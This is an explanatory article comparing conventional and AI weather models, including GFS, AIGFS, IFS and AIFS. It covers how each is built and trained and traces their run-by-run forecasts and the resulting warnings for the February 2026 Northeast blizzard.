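# AI and conventional weather models in the February 2026 Northeast blizzard

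## How conventional and AI weather models make a forecast

A blizzard struck the northeastern United States from 22 to 24 February 2026. Central Park in New York City got nearly 20 inches of snow, and parts of Long Island and Massachusetts got more than two feet. For days beforehand, the US government's main conventional weather model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), had predicted a major storm, while forecasts from newer artificial intelligence (AI) models were less certain. The press reported that conventional models had beaten AI, as in Claims Journal's *AI Got Beat by Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard*, but the leading European conventional model also did poorly, and by some measures its AI counterpart beat it.

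### Observations and the analysis

Both kinds of model start from a complete description of the atmosphere at one moment, with a temperature, wind and humidity for every point on a three-dimensional grid. Measurements alone can't provide this, because satellites, balloons, aircraft, buoys and ground stations leave large gaps, especially over the oceans, and every instrument has errors. So a forecasting centre takes the forecast it made a few hours earlier for the present moment and corrects it toward the new observations. Meteorologists call this procedure data assimilation and its result the analysis, which is the centre's best estimate of the atmosphere at that hour.

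For one quantity at one place the arithmetic is short. Call the earlier forecast $x_b$, the observation $y$, and their typical errors $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$. The analysis $x_a$ is then

$$x_a = x_b + K\,(y - x_b), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2}.$$

Suppose the earlier forecast puts the pressure at a buoy off New Jersey at 1004 hectopascals, give or take 2, and the buoy measures 1000, give or take 1. Then $K$ is 4/5 and the analysis is 1000.8, much closer to the buoy's measurement than to the forecast because the measurement is more reliable.

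An operational system solves this problem for the whole globe at once, so a reading from one buoy also changes the estimated wind and temperature around it. How far the correction should spread depends on how forecast errors at neighbouring points are correlated. The US weather agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), estimates this partly from a set of parallel short forecasts. *Overview of GFSv17* (Thomas, 2025) describes 80 of them, on a grid of about 25 kilometres. Where these forecasts differ widely, their error is probably large, so the system gives observations there more weight. NOAA calls the whole system the Global Data Assimilation System (GDAS).

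### Conventional models: equations on a grid

A conventional model divides the atmosphere into boxes and computes how the air in each one changes. Its equations express Newton's second law for moving air, the conservation of mass, energy and water, and the gas law that relates pressure to temperature and density. From the values in each box and its neighbours, the computer works out the rates of change, uses them to calculate the values a few minutes later, and repeats the process. A five-day forecast takes well over a thousand of these steps.

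The GFS is NOAA's model of this type. According to NOAA's *GFS* page, the model's boxes are about 13 kilometres wide and stacked in 127 layers, or roughly 450 million boxes worldwide. NOAA runs the GFS four times a day, forecasting 16 days ahead each time.

Much of the process that produces snow takes place within a single grid box. Ice crystals grow and stick together, and narrow plumes of air rise and mix. The model can't compute these processes directly, so its developers write approximate formulas, called parameterizations, that estimate their combined effect from the average conditions in the box. Parameterizations are a steady source of error and a large part of what changes from one version of a model to the next. The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Public Comments through May 15, 2026 on the Proposed Upgrade* (2026) lists changes for the next GFS, version 17. Many of them involve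 parameterizations, including a new scheme for clouds and precipitation, revised rules for when convection starts, and a new land surface model.

The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) is the other relevant conventional model. It is run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. American forecasters usually call it "the Euro", and it has a reputation as the best of its kind. Its grid spacing is about 0.1 degrees of latitude, or roughly 9 to 11 kilometres, which is finer than the GFS's.

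### AI models: a network applied every six hours

An AI weather model is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and it contains none of those equations. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and estimates the state six hours from now. Feeding that estimate back in as the new "now" gives hour 12, and twenty passes give a five-day forecast.

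The weights come from training on past weather. The main training archive is ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the global atmosphere since 1940. A training step takes two consecutive states from the archive, runs the network on them, compares the output with the archive's state six hours later, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind and the basis of NOAA's AI model, shows what "difference" means in practice. In the account given in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), training minimises a weighted mean of squared errors, which for one starting date is

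$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G}\sum_{j} s_j\, w_j\, a_i \left(\hat{x}_{i,j}^{\,\tau} - x_{i,j}^{\,\tau}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the forecast and $x$ the archived value, $i$ runs over the points of the grid $G$, $j$ over the variables and heights, and $\tau$ over the six-hour steps. The factor $a_i$ corrects for grid points being closer together near the poles, while $s_j$ and $w_j$ set how much each variable and height counts. Because the errors are squared, doubling an error quadruples its penalty, which favours smooth forecasts over sharp ones that might put weather features in the wrong place.

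GraphCast first transfers the weather from a 0.25-degree grid onto a coarser triangular mesh covering the globe. Sixteen layers then pass information between neighbouring mesh points, and the result is transferred back to the grid. The network has about 37 million weights. Its developers trained it on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, first on single steps and then on sequences of up to 12 steps, so that training also penalised errors that build up over three days.

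ECMWF's own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), uses the same overall approach with different components. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of training. The first used ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022 and trained the model on only six-hour forecasts for 260,000 steps. The second used ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2022 and gradually lengthened the forecasts from six hours to 72. Training took about three days on a supercomputer. The trained model produces a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

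AIFS feeds its temperature, wind and humidity forecasts back in as input for the next step. It also produces precipitation and snowfall at every step but does not feed them back. It produced no snowfall figure until ECMWF added one in the 2025 versions. A neural network without added constraints can produce physically impossible values, and an earlier AIFS often forecast negative rain. Moldovan and colleagues fixed this with a final layer that sets negative amounts to zero and computes related quantities, such as rain from convection, as a fraction of total precipitation. They did not try to make the model conserve mass or energy, as the equations of a conventional model do.

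### The models in use in February 2026

According to NOAA's *Change Log*, the agency introduced its AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS), in December 2025, two months before the blizzard. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains that NOAA's developers made the model by training GraphCast further on a mixture of their own GFS analyses, ERA5 and data from ECMWF's IFS. A 16-day AIGFS forecast needs about 0.3% of the computing that the GFS needs.

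Each of the four models also has an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts for the same period. NOAA's conventional ensemble is the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) and its AI ensemble is AIGEFS. ECMWF's conventional ensemble is the IFS ensemble and its AI ensemble is AIFS ENS.

| Model | Operator and type | Grid spacing | Starting data | Version in February 2026 | Upgrade since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
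| GFS | NOAA, conventional | 13 km | GDAS analysis | v16, from March 2021 | v17 on a 9 km grid, proposed for October 2026 |
| GEFS | NOAA, conventional, 31 members | about 25 km | GDAS analysis with small changes | v12.3.17 | v12.3.18, due 24 February 2026 |
| AIGFS | NOAA, AI | 0.25° (about 28 km) | GDAS analysis | v1.0, from December 2025 | v1.1, 27 July 2026 |
| AIGEFS | NOAA, AI, 31 members | 0.25° | the starting data of GEFS | first version, from December 2025 | |
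| IFS | ECMWF, conventional | about 0.1° | ECMWF analysis | Cycle 49r1 | Cycle 50r1, 12 May 2026 |
| AIFS Single | ECMWF, AI | 0.25° | ECMWF analysis | v1.1, from August 2025 | v2, 12 May 2026 |
| AIFS ENS | ECMWF, AI, 51 members | 0.25° | ECMWF analysis | v1, from July 2025 | v2, 12 May 2026 |

Nearly every model in the dispute has changed since the storm, and some of the changes are directly relevant to the dispute. The National Weather Service's July notice, *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026), lists a new error measure in place of the mean squared error, and credits the upgrade with better precipitation forecasts and less blurring at long range. NOAA's *Change Log* attributes a similar change to the December version. The July notice is more likely to be right, because Wang and colleagues report that v1.0 made tropical cyclone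 intensity forecasts somewhat worse, which is the problem the new measure was meant to fix. If so, the AIGFS in use in February 2026 had still been trained with the mean squared error.

ECMWF's May upgrade improved the IFS's forecasts of sudden heavy rain and retired HRES, a separate single forecast that had come to duplicate one member of the ensemble (ECMWF, 2026). Until the upgrade, ECMWF also ran several outside AI models as experiments, including GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather.

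For the last day or two before a storm, American forecasters also had regional conventional models with much finer grids. NOAA replaced most of these on 3 November 2026 with one new system, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, which updates hourly on a 3-kilometre grid.

### Why the two kinds are not independent

AIFS and AIGFS depend on conventional models for the starting data listed in the table. They start from the analyses that ECMWF and NOAA make with their conventional systems, not directly from satellite or weather balloon observations. Each analysis is built around a short forecast from a conventional model. A briefing on the May upgrade (ECMWF, 2026) lists one operational analysis as the source of initial conditions for both the IFS and AIFS. NOAA's AIGEFS uses the individual starting state of every GEFS member.

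The training data also come from the IFS. ECMWF made ERA5 by combining an older version of the IFS with decades of archived observations, so a network trained on ERA5 learns only from the IFS's reconstruction of the atmosphere. ECMWF (2026) states that it used no observations to train AIFS ENS v2.

The same documentation gives an example of this dependence. When ECMWF started the old AIFS ENS from analyses made with the new IFS cycle, the AI forecasts got worse, even though the new cycle was an improvement. ECMWF therefore had to retrain AIFS and upgrade both systems on the same day. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to changes in the analyses, which now reflected a closer coupling of ocean and atmosphere.

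When NOAA launched its AI models, National Weather Service spokesperson Erica Grow Cei said that they supplement the conventional models and rely partly on data from them, TechSpot reported. These AI models cannot currently run without the conventional systems.

Conventional and AI forecasts from the same centre start from nearly the same analysis, so if it puts a disturbance over the Pacific in slightly the wrong place, both forecasts start with that error. If the GFS beats AIFS on a storm, the cause may be the physics, or it may be that NOAA's analysis was better than ECMWF's that day. Comparisons within a centre, GFS with AIGFS and IFS with AIFS, are cleaner because most of the difference comes from how the models calculate the forecast from that analysis.

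### Runs, ensembles and melted snow

A run is a single forecast from one starting hour, and forecasters name it by that hour in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The 12 UTC run starts from the state of the atmosphere at 7 a.m. in New York in winter. Lead time is the time between the start of a run and the moment being forecast. For snow falling at 7 a.m. on Monday 23 February, the 12 UTC run of Friday 20 February had a lead time of 72 hours. A global model produces two to four runs a day, so there are many forecasts of a storm before it arrives, and the same model's accuracy can change from one run to the next.

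A single model run gives one outcome and does not show how certain it is. The atmosphere amplifies small differences, so two starting states that fit the observations equally well can lead to different storms within days. Forecasting centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with small changes to the starting data and sometimes to the model, to see how much the results differ. A big storm in New York is likely if 25 of the 31 GEFS members forecast heavy snow there, but only a risk to watch if five do. AIGEFS varies the model by using several sets of weights saved from training. NOAA also combines the 31 members of GEFS with the 31 of AIGEFS in a 62-member hybrid ensemble, HGEFS. Wang and colleagues believe NOAA was the first operational centre to do this.

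People often summarize an ensemble by its mean, which can be misleading for snowstorms. If half the members forecast 24 inches of snow for a town and the other half forecast none because their storm is farther out to sea, the mean is 12 inches, which no member forecasts. On a map, averaging many sharp storms in slightly different places produces one broad, weak storm. A weak ensemble mean can therefore come from members that all forecast a weak storm or from members that all forecast a strong storm but in different places.

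The models forecast snow as its liquid equivalent, the depth of water it would make if it melted. A common rule of thumb is that one inch of water makes ten inches of snow, but wet snow near the freezing point may yield only five inches and cold, dry snow twenty. The same 2.4 inches of water makes two feet of snow at ten to one but only one foot at five to one. The snowfall maps that circulate before a storm are made using a ratio of this kind, so two maps can differ by many inches even when the water forecasts behind them are identical. Comparing the water forecasts is a fairer test of the models because it leaves out this difference.

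### How good the two kinds are on average

By 2026, the best AI models matched or beat conventional ones on most of the usual scores. These scores are averaged over the globe or a hemisphere and over many months, and they give heavy weight to large-scale features, such as the pattern of pressure and wind several miles up. Wang and colleagues found that AIGFS generally improved on the GFS and predicted tropical cyclone tracks markedly better five to six days ahead.

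Such a gain is usually expressed as lead time. NOAA's launch announcement of December 2025, carried in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, put the advantage of AIGEFS over GEFS at 18 to 24 hours, meaning that the AI ensemble's forecast for day six is about as good as the conventional ensemble's for day five. Conventional forecasting has historically needed about a decade to gain a day. But the agency's own assessments differ on the size of the advantage. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* repeats the figure of a day, while Wang and colleagues, writing in October 2025, called the two ensembles comparable. In these sources, the hybrid of both does better than either alone, which suggests that the two kinds of model make partly different mistakes even though they share starting data.

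Average results are less favourable for rain and snow. In tests over Europe for 2023, Moldovan and colleagues found that the pre-operational AIFS predicted drizzle too often and amounts above 10 millimetres too rarely. They attributed the shortage of heavier amounts to smoothing and the coarser grid. Their revision largely removed the excess light rain.

Forecasters had little experience of how any of this would apply to an East Coast snowstorm. In January 2026, wxsniss, a member of the American Weather forum for hobbyists and professionals, wrote that this felt like the first winter in which people routinely considered AI forecasts.

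### Nor'easters and the importance of the track

A nor'easter is a large low-pressure storm that moves up the East Coast of North America. It is named for the strong northeast winds that blow onto the shore ahead of it. In winter, cold air over the continent lies beside warm air over the Gulf Stream, and this temperature contrast stores a lot of energy. The jet stream is a band of fast wind several miles up. When a dip in it swings toward the coast, air rises ahead of the dip, surface pressure falls, and a storm can strengthen quickly.

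Air circulates counterclockwise around the centre of the low. North of the centre, this circulation carries moist ocean air inland, up and over the cold air near the ground, and the moisture falls as snow. The heaviest snow usually falls in a fairly narrow band northwest of the storm's path. Toward the ocean side of that band, milder air can turn the snow to sleet or rain. On the inland side, the air is dry and the snow stops, sometimes within a few dozen miles.

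The pattern of rain and snow moves with the centre of the low. If the storm passes at the right distance southeast of New York, the band of heavy snow lies over the city and may leave two feet. If the same storm passes 50 to 100 miles farther out to sea, even at the same strength, the band falls over open water and the city, at the storm's inland edge, gets flurries. A shift of the same size toward land can bring in enough ocean air to change the snow to rain.

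A small error in a storm's heading can produce a position error of that size. Cape Hatteras in North Carolina is about 450 miles from the waters off Long Island, and over that distance a heading wrong by seven degrees puts the storm's centre some 55 miles off course. An error of thirteen degrees puts it a little over 100 miles off. The models' grids are fine enough to show the difference, since 100 miles spans about twelve grid boxes in the GFS and five or six in AIFS or AIGFS. A 100-mile error in the position of a low three or four days ahead is unremarkable in global forecasting and barely affects a score averaged over the hemisphere, but it can completely change the forecast for the eight million people in New York City.

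Nor'easters also give less notice than hurricanes, which forecasters can watch for days as they cross the ocean. A nor'easter often forms and strikes within 24 hours, according to Claims Journal. A model run made four days ahead generally has only the ingredients of a storm in its starting data. For this blizzard, those were incoming waves of cold air and moisture and a disturbance in the jet stream, which all had to meet off the coast at the right time.

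## The storm, and what the models showed from 16 to 22 February

The blizzard began as a disturbance in the jet stream over the North Pacific. It came ashore in California on 19–20 February, crossed the Rockies on the 20th with little snow, and began to organise late on the 21st, when a stalled front lay across the Southeast. A new surface low formed off North Carolina early on Sunday the 22nd and moved northeast.

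The low then strengthened very fast. Its central pressure fell 41 hectopascals in a day, from 1007 at 12 UTC on the 22nd to 966 at 12 UTC on the 23rd, according to ESSIC's *Blizzard Slames Northeast, Smashes Records* (2026), an account from a University of Maryland research centre. The textbook threshold for a "bomb cyclone" is a fall of 24 hectopascals in a day, or closer to 18 at this latitude. Satellite estimates for Monday morning imply that snow fell at two to three inches an hour in places, and a gust at Montauk Point, at the eastern end of Long Island, reached 84 miles per hour. About 30 people died, and more than 600,000 lost power.

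Central Park recorded 19.7 inches of snow. Providence, Rhode Island, had 37.9 inches at its airport, nine more than in its previous record storm, the blizzard of 1978. *Blizzard of 2026* (Smith, 2026) gives 17.1 inches for Boston and 14 for Philadelphia. Its figure for New York City, "over 29 inches", doesn't match Central Park's and may come from another part of the city. Parts of Long Island, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Connecticut and Rhode Island had more than two feet.

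Narrow bands of heavier snow account for much of this unevenness. *Recapping the mammoth Blizzard of 2026* (2026), a review by the weather site The Eyewall, compared snow reports with radar estimates of liquid equivalent. Both were highest in southeastern New England, Long Island, the New York area, and a strip between Trenton and Philadelphia. Radar estimates in those places tended to exceed 2.25 inches of water.

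### Where the accounts conflict

Bloomberg Law's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026) reports that the GFS "stood alone in predicting massive impacts", while AI systems were less certain. But The Eyewall published a map from an AIFS run on Tuesday 17 February, nearly six days before the storm's peak, that showed heavy precipitation in the right region.

Both accounts are right about some of the runs. Other models agreed with the GFS on the 16th and 17th, but almost no other model did from the night of the 17th until the evening of the 19th. On the 20th other models shifted to agree with it, and NOAA's own AI model went furthest in the same direction.

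The table lists the model runs by UTC date. Forecasters and hobbyists described most of these runs in words as the maps came in, often giving the day but not the hour. A dash means no account in this section describes that model's run. Amounts in inches are snow, and those for the 20th apply to the Interstate 95 corridor between Philadelphia and New York.

| Runs of | GFS | AIGFS | IFS | AIFS | Other models |
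|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Feb | Major snowstorm in southern New England | — | Storm out to sea, or grazing the coast | Accounts conflict | UKMET and ICON: major storm. Canadian: snowy low a day earlier |
| 17 Feb | Over 24 in. in parts of New Jersey and Massachusetts | — | No storm at first, then one in a later run | Heavy precipitation in a morning run, gone that night | — |
| 18 Feb | Strong storm, by later accounts | — | Closer to the coast than before | Weaker, moving back toward a storm | Most farther offshore |
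| 19 Feb | 18–25 in. in Philadelphia | Well below its next run (18 UTC) | A few inches (18 UTC) | Slightly above its next run (18 UTC) | UKMET: complete miss (12 UTC) |
| 20 Feb, 12 UTC | 12–24 in. | 15–21 in. | 4–7 in. | 7–10 in. | UKMET: 6–10 in. Canadian: 4–6 in. |
| 21 Feb | Major storm | — | Major storm, but too dry | — | General agreement on the track |
| 22 Feb | Wetter than the IFS | — | Still too dry | Wetter than the IFS | — |

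### Monday 16 and Tuesday 17 February

On Monday morning, forecasters at the National Weather Service's Boston office were more concerned with a weak system due on Wednesday than with the weekend. They were already consulting AI models alongside conventional ones, and in their *Area Forecast Discussion* (2026), issued at 6:13 a.m., they noted that the AI versions of the GFS and of ECMWF's model put Wednesday's front near Long Island Sound, farther south than the conventional models did. For the weekend, they named no model and wrote only that the forecasts diverged considerably after Friday.

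By 3 p.m. Bob Thompson, a retired National Weather Service meteorologist, had compared the models' weekend forecasts in Blue Hill Observatory's *Significant Weather Outlook* (2026). He reported that the GFS and UKMET (the British Met Office's global model) both forecast a fairly intense coastal storm, with major snow across some or most of southern New England on Sunday night and Monday, which is when it fell. The Canadian model had a snowy coastal low on Saturday night instead. Thompson thought the pattern was too uncertain for a specific forecast.

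*February 23rd Blizzard* (2026), a local weather blog's retrospective, adds ICON, the German weather service's model, to the models that showed hints of a blizzard around the 16th. According to the blog, the IFS kept the storm out to sea or had it only graze the coast. So a week ahead, three conventional models from three countries had forecast something like the real storm, but the IFS, the leading European model, had not.

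It is unclear what AIFS showed on the 16th. The same blog groups it with the Canadian model as showing much less, but a member of the American Weather forum wrote in the thread *The Allsnow Blizzard of 2026* (Rjay, 2026) that AIFS had been "really amplified" with this system since late the previous weekend. "Amplified" refers to the depth of the dip in the jet stream. A model can forecast a deep dip and still put the surface low too far east, so the two descriptions could both be accurate. Neither source gives the hour of a model run.

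The record is better for Tuesday the 17th. Weatherboy's *Forecast Models Suggest Significant Snowstorm for New Jersey & Southeastern New England* (2026) reported that the GFS had produced a weekend snowstorm for several runs in a row. Its latest forecast showed heavy snow from eastern Maryland to coastal New England, with more than two feet in parts of New Jersey and southeastern Massachusetts. According to *February 23rd Blizzard*, a GFS run that day had a low of 967 hectopascals over "the benchmark", East Coast forecasters' name for the point at 40° north, 70° west, about 90 miles south of Nantucket and 210 miles east of New York City. A strong winter low passing near this point often brings heavy snow to southern New England. The real storm's lowest pressure was about 965 hectopascals.

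The IFS forecast changed during the day on the 17th. Its earlier runs had no such storm, according to Weatherboy, but its latest run did, with snow in northern New Jersey and New York and rain to the south.

The best early AIFS forecast was the Tuesday morning run, whose signal for the storm The Eyewall called "quite robust". That night's run no longer showed the storm, and the signal did not fully return until Friday, though the runs in between moved in the right direction. The AIFS forecasts still became consistent sooner than those of the IFS.

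The ensemble forecasts complicate the account of a confident GFS. In a Tuesday discussion that Weatherboy quoted, the National Weather Service office at Mount Holly, New Jersey, reported that GEFS, the GFS's own ensemble, gave only a 10 to 20% chance of four inches or more of snow. The office's forecasters described the Canadian ensemble, the IFS ensemble and AIFS ENS as "more bullish which is a bit concerning". The National Blend of Models, NOAA's statistical combination of many forecasts, gave a 30 to 40% chance.

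On the day a single GFS run predicted two feet of snow, few of the 31 members of NOAA's ensemble, the GEFS, predicted even four inches in the same area. The GEFS therefore gave less reason for worry that day than ECMWF's AI ensemble did. The claim that the GFS predicted the storm first applies only to the single high-resolution run.

ESSIC reports that on Monday afternoon the Weather Prediction Center, the National Weather Service's national forecasting office in Maryland, noted "some potential" for a coastal low, and that on Tuesday it marked the coast for possible heavy snow on the 22nd and 23rd. The National Weather Service's *Coastal Waters Forecast for Massachusetts and Rhode Island* (2026), issued from Boston on Tuesday afternoon, warned of a rapidly intensifying low passing near or southeast of the benchmark.

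### Wednesday 18 and Thursday 19 February

Overnight, most of the models moved the storm out to sea. Thompson described this as the overall trend in both single runs and ensembles in Blue Hill Observatory's *Significant Weather Blog* (2026), posted at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. But the IFS, which had been showing "a complete miss", now brought the storm close enough to affect some of southern New England. Thompson was fairly sure that a strong storm would form somewhere off the mid-Atlantic coast, but expected it to be another 36 to 48 hours before he could be confident about its track.

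AIFS dropped the storm from its forecast on Tuesday night, which fits this pattern. Most of the conventional models also wavered at the time. Thompson did not list the GFS as an exception to the offshore trend, but The Eyewall and *February 23rd Blizzard* both said afterwards that it had kept the storm in its forecasts. The GFS runs from Thursday support them, but neither source gives figures for Wednesday. In Maine, the National Weather Service's *Weather Summary for Maine and New Hampshire* (2026), written on Wednesday afternoon, predicted that the largest amounts would stay offshore.

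The forecast threat from the storm was lowest on Thursday morning. NY NJ PA Weather (2026), a regional forecasting service, expected an area of low pressure "well to the southeast" on Sunday and scattered rain or snow showers. The Washington Times (2026) quoted television meteorologists in Washington as saying that current model runs showed the storm staying just offshore. The 12 UTC run of UKMET, which had agreed with the GFS on Monday, now showed the storm missing the New York area completely.

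The GFS did not follow them. Its 06 UTC run on Thursday forecast 24.9 inches of snow in Philadelphia, and its 12 and 18 UTC runs forecast 18 inches each. These figures come from a log in BigEastPhil's thread *OT* on a college sports forum, where the member RU848789 summarised each set of runs as it arrived. The log is a hobbyist's reading of snowfall maps, but RU848789 names the model and run throughout, which few of the professional accounts do.

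The GFS was less isolated among the ensembles. In an American Weather forum post at 11:03 a.m. on Thursday, preserved in Rjay's thread, jconsor wrote that GEFS and the Canadian ensemble were closer than the IFS ensemble to the two AI ensembles, AIFS ENS and AIGEFS. The AI ensembles had a deeper dip in the jet stream and an upper-level low closer to the mid-Atlantic coast, both of which favour a storm near land. jconsor therefore gave the IFS ensemble less weight and suspected that its dip was too shallow, a familiar error.

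That post is good evidence that not all of Thursday's AI guidance missed the storm. But it doesn't cover snow amounts, which AIGFS was predicting poorly.

According to the same log, the 00 UTC Friday run of AIGFS was "much snowier" than its previous run, at 18 UTC on Thursday. The 00 UTC run had four to eight inches along the Interstate 95 corridor, so the 18 UTC run must have had well below that. The 18 UTC run of the GFS had 18 inches in Philadelphia. Both models start from NOAA's analysis, so the gap came from how they calculated the forecast from it, and here the GFS's equations did better than AIGFS's neural network.

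The two ECMWF models differed in the opposite direction, with AIFS forecasting slightly more snow than the IFS. Judging by RU848789's comparisons with the following run, the 18 UTC AIFS run had slightly more than four to six inches along the corridor, and the IFS had a few inches. Both were far below what fell in New York.

Late on Thursday evening, the Mount Holly office still thought the storm could be anything from an intense low close to the coast to a weaker one far out at sea. Its forecasters, who named no AI model, noted that the GEFS mean had shifted toward the coast. They thought the storm might fall between these extremes, deepening offshore but more slowly than in the most aggressive models.

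### Friday 20 February

The forecasts came together over the next three sets of runs. Maps from the 00 UTC run of the 20th reached New York late on the evening of the 19th, which is why some accounts date the turn to Thursday and others to Friday. RU848789's readings in BigEastPhil's thread give these ranges, in inches of snow, for the Interstate 95 corridor:

| Model | 00 UTC | 06 UTC | 12 UTC |
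|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | 10–15 | 18–26 | 12–24 |
| AIGFS | 4–8 | 8–14 | 15–21 |
| AIFS | 4–6 | 4–6 | 7–10 |
| IFS | 3–6 | 1–5 | 4–7 |
| ICON | 3–6 | 6–12 | 7–10 |
| UKMET | 2–3 | — | 6–10 |
| Canadian | 2–4 | — | 4–6 |

The GFS row is a little less precise than the others because RU848789 gave the GFS amounts by distance north or south. The first two entries are for central New Jersey, and the third runs from well north of New York City down to central New Jersey. Google's AI model WeatherNext 2 forecast four to six inches in its 00 UTC run, the same as AIFS.

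At 00 UTC the GFS still forecast at least twice as much snow along the corridor as the other models. By 12 UTC the AIGFS forecast had roughly tripled, catching up with the GFS. That is a large jump for a forecast three days ahead, and a forecaster on Friday morning could reasonably have wondered which of the three AIGFS runs to believe. AIFS changed much less and was at or above the IFS in all three runs, though their ranges overlap. RU848789 wrote that the IFS had "officially caved to the GFS" at 12 UTC, but that IFS run forecast only four to seven inches along the corridor, well short of the GFS.

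The GFS, known for its consistency, always forecast a major storm, but its snowfall totals for Philadelphia varied so much that a resident following only the GFS would have had little idea how much snow to expect. The total went from 18 inches on Thursday afternoon to 12 that evening, then to 30 in Friday's 06 UTC run and 22 in the next. Philadelphia received 14 inches.

The models also disagreed about the storm's strength. Early on Friday, Climate Impact Company's *SUN/MON Northeast Coastal Storm Could Produce Blizzard Conditions* (2026) reported that the GFS forecast a 958-hectopascal low southeast of Nantucket on Monday afternoon, while the IFS forecast about 972 in the same place. The measured minimum was about 965. Judged by central pressure alone, the GFS forecast too strong a storm and the IFS too weak a storm, each by about 7 hectopascals.

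At 3:10 a.m., before most of this had arrived, the Weather Prediction Center's *Short Range Forecast Discussion* (2026) put the chance of at least minor winter impacts at 50 to 70% and noted "a fair amount of uncertainty". In a mid-afternoon post for Blue Hill Observatory on Friday, Thompson called the GFS "amazingly consistent" over its past several runs and wrote that the other models had shifted the track dramatically west within 24 hours. The low was now forecast to pass over the benchmark or a little outside it.

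Thompson also suggested a cause. A strong dip in the jet stream had been moving south from Alaska, over an ocean with few weather balloons. As it neared North America, balloon stations began to measure it properly, which Thompson says usually happens about 72 hours before a storm like this. The new data would have corrected a chain of errors. A stronger Pacific dip builds a stronger northward bulge in the jet stream over western North America, which sharpens the next dip downstream, over the Appalachians. The sharper dip then swings toward the coast and sets off the nor'easter.

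jconsor had made a related point on Thursday, when all the models shifted toward the deeper dip after taking in observations from reconnaissance aircraft. Better data can explain why the other models came round. It is a poorer explanation of why the GFS had the storm earlier, because the GFS was working from much the same sparse observations over the Pacific. NOAA may have made a better analysis from them, or the GFS may have made errors that happened to cancel. The gap between the GFS and AIGFS on Thursday suggests that the analysis wasn't the whole reason.

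### Saturday 21 and Sunday 22 February

By early Saturday the model forecasts agreed on the main points. The National Weather Service's New York office, in a 4:21 a.m. discussion copied into Rjay's thread, wrote that guidance had "congealed" around a low passing near the benchmark on Monday morning at about 970 hectopascals. Most models showed its pressure falling by 25 to 30 hectopascals in twelve hours. Forecasters had issued the first blizzard warnings by then, and at 10 a.m. Blue Hill Observatory said confidence was high, with up to two feet of snow possible in eastern Massachusetts.

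The snow amounts were less certain than the track. The New York office reported that three conventional ensembles, from NOAA, ECMWF and Canada, averaged about a foot of snow at the coast. The IFS ensemble lowered that average because it placed the storm farther east. The office also consulted the National Blend of Models, which predicted 14 to 24 inches across the area, with a one-in-ten chance of more than two to three feet. The forecasters didn't mention any AI ensemble in their discussion, so it is unclear whether AIFS ENS or AIGEFS influenced this forecast.

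On Sunday, as the low formed off North Carolina, the National Weather Service's marine forecasters in Boston wrote in their 4:05 a.m. bulletin that they expected a powerful storm near the benchmark the next day, with northeast winds up to 60 knots. The IFS now predicted the storm, but even a run only six hours ahead had too little precipitation. The Eyewall found that the GFS and ECMWF's own AIFS did better in most cases.

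## How forecasters decided on warnings, and how the result was reported

### The first alerts

The National Weather Service office in Upton, on Long Island, which is responsible for New York City, issued its first alert for the storm, a winter storm watch, on Friday 20 February. A watch means that a dangerous storm is possible, while a warning means that forecasters expect one. The city passed the watch on to residents at 1:27 p.m. in Notify NYC's *Winter Storm Watch* (2026), which forecast 6 to 10 inches of snow and gusts up to 40 miles per hour between Sunday morning and Monday evening.

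David Stark, a forecaster at Upton, told Bloomberg that the staff had waited until Friday because the storm's path was still uncertain. They did not want to create "a false sense of alarm" (as reprinted in Claims Journal).

New York had been through such an alarm in January 2015, when Stark was already at Upton. Forecasts went as high as 36 inches, and officials closed roads in advance. Central Park had 7.9 inches by 7 a.m. on the day of the storm, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2015). The storm had passed only 50 to 75 miles from its predicted track, and Mattituck, 85 miles east of the park, got two feet. "Everyone went with the Euro and it was wrong," Rob Carolan, a private forecaster, told Insurance Journal (2015). The GFS had predicted a track farther east and less snow, which was closer to what happened. Stark did not cite 2015 as a reason for waiting in 2026, but that storm shows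 the risk of warning early when the track is in doubt.

The range of 6 to 10 inches was close to what AIFS, ICON and UKMET forecast on Friday morning, and well below what the GFS and AIGFS forecast. The National Weather Service's *Winter Storm Watch* (2026), which Upton reissued at 10:35 p.m. that day, still listed 6 to 10 inches for all five boroughs and most of the suburbs. Weatherboy's *Winter Storm Watches Up for Northeast Coast; Blizzard Potential Sunday-Monday* (2026) quoted the agency's caution that the amounts would probably change as the track became clearer.

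The forecast changed overnight, and on Saturday the agency issued blizzard warnings for the city, Long Island and much of the coast, with one to two feet of snow possible in many areas, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *New York City-area blizzard warning suddenly upgraded, 2 feet of snow possible* (2026). That afternoon the forecast for the city was 13 to 17 inches, according to the Washington Examiner's *East Coast braces for blizzard conditions this weekend* (2026). Central Park got 19.7 inches, about twice the top of Friday's range and more than the top of Saturday's.

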